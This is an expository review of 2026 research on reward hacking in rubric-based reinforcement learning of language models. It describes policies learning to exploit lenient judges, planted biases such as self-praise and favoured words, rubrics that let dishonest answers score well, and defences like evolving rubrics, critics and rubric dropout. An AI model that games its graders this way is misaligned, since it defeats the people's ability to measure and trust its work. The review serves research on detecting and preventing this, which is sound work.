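A policy can exploit a rubric score in two ways. The judge may credit criteria that a text doesn't meet, or a text may meet the criteria and still be poor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these failures. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B,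 which is more accurate but costs more to run.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses but was not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in most of its errors it gave credit that the panel did not.

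Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how much of what the policy was learning at each stage was false. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$ If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the panel rejects the first and the last, the rate is $4/8=50\%$.

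| Field | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | stays between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays between 19% and 28% |

A rate of 65% covers only the latest credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the final score was false. The rate can also rise because a policy has used up the real improvements within its reach, so that more of the remaining new credits are mistakes. The panel's scores measure the real improvement. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 350, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, so the policy lost a small part of its improvement late in training.

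Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The problem also occurred in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

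They also collected 53,447 false credits and had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each. Three kinds of error account for nearly all of them. Suppose a rubric criterion requires an answer to state that plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table gives invented responses to that criterion.

| Judge's error | Share of false credits | Response that wrongly gets credit |
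|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States that plasma increases more than red cells but omits the dilution |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | States that the total volume of blood increases in pregnancy |

The judge made the first error even though its instructions were to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more and more of the kinds of text that judges already misgraded, rather than finding new kinds of trick.

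The reference panel also consists of models, which limits the result for the strong judge more than for the weak one. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80, about the same as the panel's members. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

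Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore be the panel's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates conservative because the panel rejects a credit only when all three models reject it, but all three can make the same mistake. They also ran each configuration only once and in only two fields, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary between runs or differ on tasks such as fiction.

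### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each question. They then computed how probable the policy found each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference per token:

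$$\Delta=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric and $|y|$ is the response length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric is more probable when the rubric is present. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap moves towards zero, the responses the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

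This works only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standards they were. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model met 75% of the medical criteria by weight when given the rubric and 25% without it. Its score with the rubric stayed between 75% and 83% throughout the run with the weak judge, so the gap between the two scores measured progress towards a steady target.

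In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will usually correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training score was still near its maximum at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped improving.

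Stopping at the right moment helped only modestly in these experiments. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, the version with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, while the version chosen by training score was 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The gap would be a more useful signal in runs that collapse, as Yang and colleagues' science run did.

Its main weakness is that it treats the rubric as the definition of a good response. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept shrinking to the end, which suggests continued improvement, but grading without the rubric gave very different results.

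### What the rubric leaves out

On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model to the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it chose the original on 78.4%. Errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the panel applied the rubrics in the first comparison.

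The ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant statement it shouldn't.

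During training, the share of criteria met in the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share in the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Adding safety disclaimers is an especially easy way to earn credit, and the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Responses that met more of the inclusion criteria also made more claims, including more false ones. But the proportion of claims that were false barely correlated with the number of criteria met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from saying more, and a strict length limit might prevent many of them. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations and that they didn't test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

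A comparison with HealthBench offers some indirect support. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and to things a response should avoid. On HealthBench's prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the first set. The prompts also differ, so the rubrics may not account for the whole difference.

It is less certain that the trained policy was worse for a human reader. When the panel graded without rubrics, its instructions were to consider padding specifically and to mark down long lists with several errors. These standards are reasonable, but they closely match the policy's faults, and no doctors or patients compared the two sets of responses. The human experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model's research plans even though they were more complicated, but a word limit may have restricted how much length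 the model could add to be thorough.

A rubric can also contain a mistake. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 recent models write grading rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% then scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

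A dishonest answer could score at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. A capable model wrote the dishonest answers after reading the rubric, but a policy in training doesn't see the rubric and would have to find the same weakness by trial and error. These rates therefore indicate how often the rubrics can be exploited more than how often a policy would learn to exploit them.

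Qin and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 difficult questions, they kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same, and the measured rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending on which model did the check. This is a reason to be cautious about exact figures from any reference panel of models, including Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rates.

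### Planting a bias to see whether the policy finds it

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge grades each response by a rubric. A second looks for a planted feature and adds a bonus if it is present:

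$$R_{\text{training}}=R_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum, while the researchers track the clean score separately. They planted four biases, one at a time, which made the judge favour particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise in the response, or a rigid format such as a three-part structure. They tested each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for a total of eight runs.

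The policy exploited the bias in six of them. The table gives the step at which both the planted feature and the difference between the two scores became clearly visible.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | step 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
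| HealthBench | Format | not during the run | – |
| VerInstruct | Words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not during the run | – |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the feature appears in responses that do the task well by the odds that it appears in those that don't. If 40% of good responses and 50% of poor ones contain it, the odds are $0.4/0.6$ and $0.5/0.5$, so the ratio is 0.67. On each dataset, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues explain that training on real quality also reinforces features that tend to accompany good responses. Self-praise at first appeared mostly in poor responses, so the clean score discouraged it while the bonus encouraged it.

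Six runs are a small sample for such a rule, and the ratio depends on how many steps it is measured over. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, it was 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for words on HealthBench, even though the policy exploited the words 210 steps sooner than the format. Two runs probably showed no exploitation because the favoured features were rare. Medical answers seldom have the favoured format by chance, and responses to VerInstruct's instructions seldom end with a warm closing.

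Once exploitation began, the share of responses containing the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, with format the exception. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and at least 95% for the others, so the small model's limited ability may have protected it from exploiting the format. A more capable model would presumably lack that protection.

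Exploitation also reduced performance on separate tests. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares responses, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the damage, perhaps because its judge shares some of the preferences that the model had learned to satisfy.

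Two of the researchers checked the clean judge by grading responses from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close enough to trust the large divergences but probably not small ones.

The planted bonus is half the full range of the clean score, and a real judge's bias is likely to be smaller. With a smaller bonus of 0.3, the model still learned to exploit words on HealthBench, but at step 133 instead of step 91. Even a tiny bias can matter when responses are otherwise equal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies the bias.

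ChatGPT was released to the public with a word bias of this kind. Its mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, which draws on OpenAI's account. OpenAI traced the increase to the reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the bias to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblin mentions rose again in that model even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

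## Revising the score while training continues

A score that guides training well at first can fail later because the policy starts to write texts that the evaluator misjudges. It can also stop being useful because the policy has succeeded. If every text for a prompt meets every criterion in the rubric, the scores tie and the policy learns nothing from them.

Such ties can become common suddenly. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and each text has the same independent chance of meeting each one. All eight texts in a group get full marks about 2% of the time when that chance is 95%, and 45% of the time when it is 99%.

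Changing the rubric on a fixed timetable doesn't necessarily prevent ties. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to alternate every 50 steps between answering prompts and writing the rubrics that score the answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed this approach with Qwen3-8B and checked the same 100 prompts throughout training. Between 27% and 32% of groups of answers had identical scores at the checks up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the last 500 steps.

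A more careful approach is to revise the score when a trusted measure shows that the score has stopped working. The developer trains the policy for a while, then tests its newest texts with a measure too expensive to use at every step, such as ratings from expert readers. If the texts are getting worse, the developer pauses training, asks experts to judge some of the newest texts, and uses their judgements to repair the score before resuming.

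### Repairing a grader with an expert's comments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested this loop on two kinds of writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote experiment plans, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged, and Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, which Claude Opus 4.1 judged. The two judges stood in for human experts, and each gave a critique and a score out of 100. During training, a weaker grader based on the same model as the policy scored the texts.

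Ye and Benton report each method's performance gap recovered, the share it achieves of the improvement that comes from training directly on the expert's scores:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{E_{\text{method}}-E_{\text{start}}}{E_{\text{expert}}-E_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's average score for the starting policy, the policy trained with the method, or the policy trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training added 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a method that added 13 points for stories would recover a third of the gap. Long training on the expert's scores made the texts too alike, so Ye and Benton chose where to cut it off, and the upper limit depends partly on that choice.

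| How the weak grader worked | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Never revised | 8% | 39% |
| New grading prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's reviews, smaller runs | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's reviews, largest run | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

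A strong model revised the grading prompt by comparing the expert's and the weak grader's reviews of ten texts, then writing a rubric to bring the grader's scores closer to the expert's. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 such prompts, measured how well each one's advantages correlated with the expert's on 800 texts, and averaged the scores from the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new texts. If the expert's average score had fallen by about a standard deviation, Ye and Benton generated a new round of prompts. Otherwise, they continued training.

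The story run went through four rounds and used about 3,000 expert judgements, but performance hardly rose after the first revision. For plans, the revised prompts did no better than the original one. Most of the judgements went into choosing prompts and checking for over-optimisation. Ye and Benton also tried to pick more informative texts for the expert to review, such as those the weak grader scored inconsistently or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but the resulting prompts were no better than those from randomly chosen texts.

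Ye and Benton got better results by fine-tuning the weak grader to reproduce the expert's whole review: the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. The smallest story run started with 3,000 reviews of the untrained policy's stories and added 1,500 reviews of the policy's newest stories every 500 steps. The largest started with 20,000 reviews and added 10,000 every 800 steps. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on only a few reviews made the story grader agree with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning.

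Another experiment suggests that reviews of recent texts are especially useful. Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from the beginning with graders saved from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on texts like the untrained policy's, but after several hundred training steps the later graders agreed better. Policies trained with the second- and third-round graders closed the whole gap, while one trained with the first-round grader did not. The later graders had also learned from more reviews, so recency may not explain the whole difference.

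### Why the comments helped

Ye and Benton tested whether scores alone would be enough by training another story grader to predict only the expert's score, using as many texts as in the largest run. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised within 200 steps every time.

A likely reason is that many features of a story can predict its score among the texts the policy currently writes. If the better stories happen to contain more dialogue, a grader trained only on scores may reward dialogue, and the policy can then raise a bad story's score by adding dialogue. In a critique, a conversation might instead be praised for revealing a character's secret. That quality would still separate good stories from bad ones even after every story is full of dialogue.

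The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because the score-only grader also couldn't reason in writing before giving a score, and such reasoning mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Ye and Benton tested the comments more directly. They showed the weak grader the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own reviews, and fine-tuned it on those reviews. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the expert's full reviews of the same number of texts. Human experts might therefore need only to write comments, without also giving consistent scores out of 100.

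### Why a late repair may not work

Repairing the grader doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so they checked for it often when they revised prompts. Grading prompts written after a period of training generally agreed less with the expert than the first prompts had. In later rounds, the grader's scores were also near their maximum, which left little room to distinguish better stories from worse ones.

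Once almost every story is long and incoherent, even a perfect grader has few good ones to reward. The decline can be abrupt. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700 as the stories became extremely long and switched between languages. A developer who saves the policy at every check can return to a version from before the decline.

These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. The expert that judged the final texts had also supplied the reviews that trained the grader, so the experiments show that a policy can learn to satisfy a particular expert with fewer judgements. Human readers may have different tastes. For example, the story expert's instructions described it as generally disliking clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

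### Rubrics that change with the policy

Developers can revise a rubric by adding and dropping criteria, without retraining the judge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu* while training Qwen3-8B to search for information and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model read search results for each question and wrote a few permanent criteria. At each training step, another model read the policy's answers and search results, then wrote new criteria for strengths or faults that the existing rubric missed. A program dropped any added criterion on which every answer got the same mark, and kept a limited number of those that separated the answers most.

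To illustrate the mechanism, the researchers trained the model repeatedly on one request, for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The rubric initially had one criterion, that the answer mention the first paper on the method. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey, which the fixed rubric could not penalise. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training continued. The experiment shows how a new criterion can correct an unexpected fault, but it exaggerates how much an ordinary rubric would benefit, because the starting rubric was so sparse.

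In the full experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average on three of these benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on, so most of the improvement seems to come from the permanent criteria and the other rewards. The method doesn't require a stronger model to write the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B wrote and applied the rubrics, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini did.

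In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained the rubric writer. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward is its answer's average score. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when its rubric gives the answers different scores, covers distinct qualities, resembles a rubric that physicians wrote, and helps the policy revise its answers. The last two conditions matter because a rubric can separate answers by something useless, such as the number of headings.

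The researchers trained on medical questions from HealthBench. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B on difficult HealthBench questions, another medical dataset, and FollowBench, which tests instruction following.

| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed rubrics by physicians | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
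| Trained rubric writer, guided by those rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Trained rubric writer, no outside rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without outside rubrics, the method still helped on HealthBench but lowered the other two results below the starting point. The rubric writer probably settled on criteria that suited the training questions but did not transfer well to others. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used the same judge model for training and evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from exploiting that judge.

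*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on writing, using three separate judges for the final test. Its system can change both the criteria and how it turns them into a score. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its average, while a separate penalty can lower its score substantially. Every five training steps, a designer model looks for faults in recent answers and their scores, then proposes several changes. The current and proposed versions of the scoring system score the same saved answers. The system adopts a change only if it corrects the fault without disturbing the scores of sound answers or erasing useful differences between answers.

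| Qwen3-4B | Writing quality | Reward hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Reward hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The benefit was large for role-play but less than a point for writing. Li and colleagues defined the kinds of reward hacking before comparing the methods and didn't show these definitions to the designer model, so the lower rates of reward hacking don't come from designing the score around the test.

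They also used the final scoring system from that run, unchanged, from the start of a new one. Quality reached only 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play. Corrections aimed at a trained policy's faults may be less useful for a policy that makes different mistakes. If so, developers can't save effort by reusing the final scoring system from an earlier run.

### Training a critic to find errors

A developer can train a second model, called a critic, to find whatever is wrong with each text, instead of maintaining a list of criteria. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a biography, the critic picks a claim that is probably false, and an external program checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if the claim is false and 0 otherwise, and the policy gets the opposite score.

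The policy's aim is to write a text $y$ that passes even its hardest check:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_{c\sim\text{critic}}\big[V(x,y,c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the claim or requirement the critic chooses, and $V$ is 1 if the text passes the check and 0 if it fails. When a text has few errors, a random check will rarely find one. In a biography with 27 claims, three of them false, it would find a false claim one time in nine. A good critic finds false claims more often, and as the policy stops making familiar errors, the critic has to learn to find others.

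This method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the critic. With the critic, the biographies averaged slightly fewer correct facts (24.3 against 25.1) but also fewer false ones (3.0 against 3.8). Wu and colleagues also report that critics work better when they keep learning than when they are fixed.

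The method depends on the external check. A program can test code, and Wikipedia can confirm a date of birth, but neither can show whether a chapter plan is dull. A model judge could decide instead, but the critic might then learn to raise objections that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Making a fixed rubric harder to exploit

Some faults are easier to correct before training starts. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 training steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 on their four benchmarks. The average was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with rubrics written from search results. The search results made the criteria more specific, with about 56% stating a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory.

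A developer can also try to exploit a rubric before the policy does. The developer could use Qin and colleagues' test, in which a capable model reads the rubric and writes a dishonest answer designed to score well. If that answer scores as well as an honest one, the developer can rewrite the criteria that rewarded it and test again. This finds only the faults that the attacking model can find, but it requires no training.

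Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which keeps the criteria as written but uses only some of them at each training step. A program randomly leaves out about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and calculates the score from the rest. It leaves out the same criteria for every answer in a group so that the scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score on steps that omit that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage.

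The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, first at their highest and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak scores with and without dropout were much closer, especially in medicine, so dropout adds little for a developer who can stop training at the peak. It is more useful when frequent checks with a better judge are too expensive, because it requires no extra judging during training.

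Dropout has less effect when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout leaves them out together, so the requirement is absent half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this further improved the stronger judge's scores. Neither version of dropout can add a requirement that the rubric never contained.

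### Deciding when to revise

A check on 100 texts shows only roughly whether quality has fallen. Suppose an expert's scores for stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 1.4. A real decline of 1 point could easily go unnoticed, and a measured fall of 2 points could be chance. Using the same prompts at each check removes some of the noise, because hard topics affect both averages equally. Waiting for two low results in a row avoids some false alarms, but the policy can get worse in the meantime.

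Checks by human experts also take time. Scoring 100 research plans every 50 steps of a 500-step run requires 1,000 expert judgements, about as many as a clean measurement of advantage correlation needs.

Chen and colleagues use ties as a signal that takes less work to obtain. Their system pauses the policy's training when too many groups have high and nearly identical scores, trains the rubric writer until it stops improving, and then returns to the policy. It also checks whether the scores are tied because the answers are alike. If the answers use similar words and have similar meanings, the system leaves the group out of the update. If the answers differ, it saves the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones as training material for the rubric writer.

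With the same number of policy updates, this method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EVOLM's fixed timetable. A version that kept the sorting of tied groups but used a fixed timetable also averaged 71.3, so the timing seems to matter. However, most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the effect may differ for fiction or research plans.

Ties also can't show that a score is rewarding the wrong quality. In Chen and colleagues' system, the old rubric is used to rank two saved answers, and training rewards the new rubric for widening the gap between them. If the old ranking was wrong, the new rubric is trained to repeat the mistake with a wider gap. EVOLM has a similar weakness because some of its training pairs treat a newer answer as better than an older one, which is false once the policy has started to get worse. Correcting such errors requires judgements from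 outside the system.

### Keeping progress measurable

Once the score changes, comparing its new values with old ones no longer shows how much the policy has improved. If the average rises from 0.70 to 0.85 under one rubric, then falls to 0.60 when the developer adds harder criteria, the policy may be no worse than before. Scoring the same saved texts with both versions, as EvoRS does, separates the effect of the new rubric from the effect of training. But Shao and colleagues found that the models from DR Tulu's runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. Tracking progress therefore also requires a separate measure that stays the same throughout training.

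Repeated use makes that measure less trustworthy too. Suppose a developer saves 12 equally good versions of a policy and measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The version with the highest result will appear about 1.6 points better than it is, on average, because the developer has selected for lucky errors. Choosing among many grading prompts by testing them on the same texts has a similar effect. Ye and Benton chose their story-grading prompts using 50 of the 150 prompts in their evaluation set, so their results for revised prompts may be slightly too high.

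Using the trusted measure to repair the score also passes that measure's biases on to the policy. If the expert overrates stories with sad endings, a grader revised to match the expert's reviews will overrate them too, and the policy will write more of them. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this bias if the same expert judges the final stories, so the final test needs different judges as well as different prompts.

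For a model that plans novels, a developer could divide the books as follows.

| Books | Use |
|---|---|
| Training books | Training the policy and collecting expert comments to repair the score |
| Checking books | Deciding when to stop and which versions of the policy and score to keep |
| Final books | One test after all these decisions |

The developer shouldn't use the final books until the policy, the score and the method of analysis are settled. The precautions against recall and leaks through search also apply to any model that writes rubrics. Readers who wrote comments during training shouldn't judge the final plans. If the developer revises the score because of a disappointing result, the final books become checking books, and the next final test needs new books.
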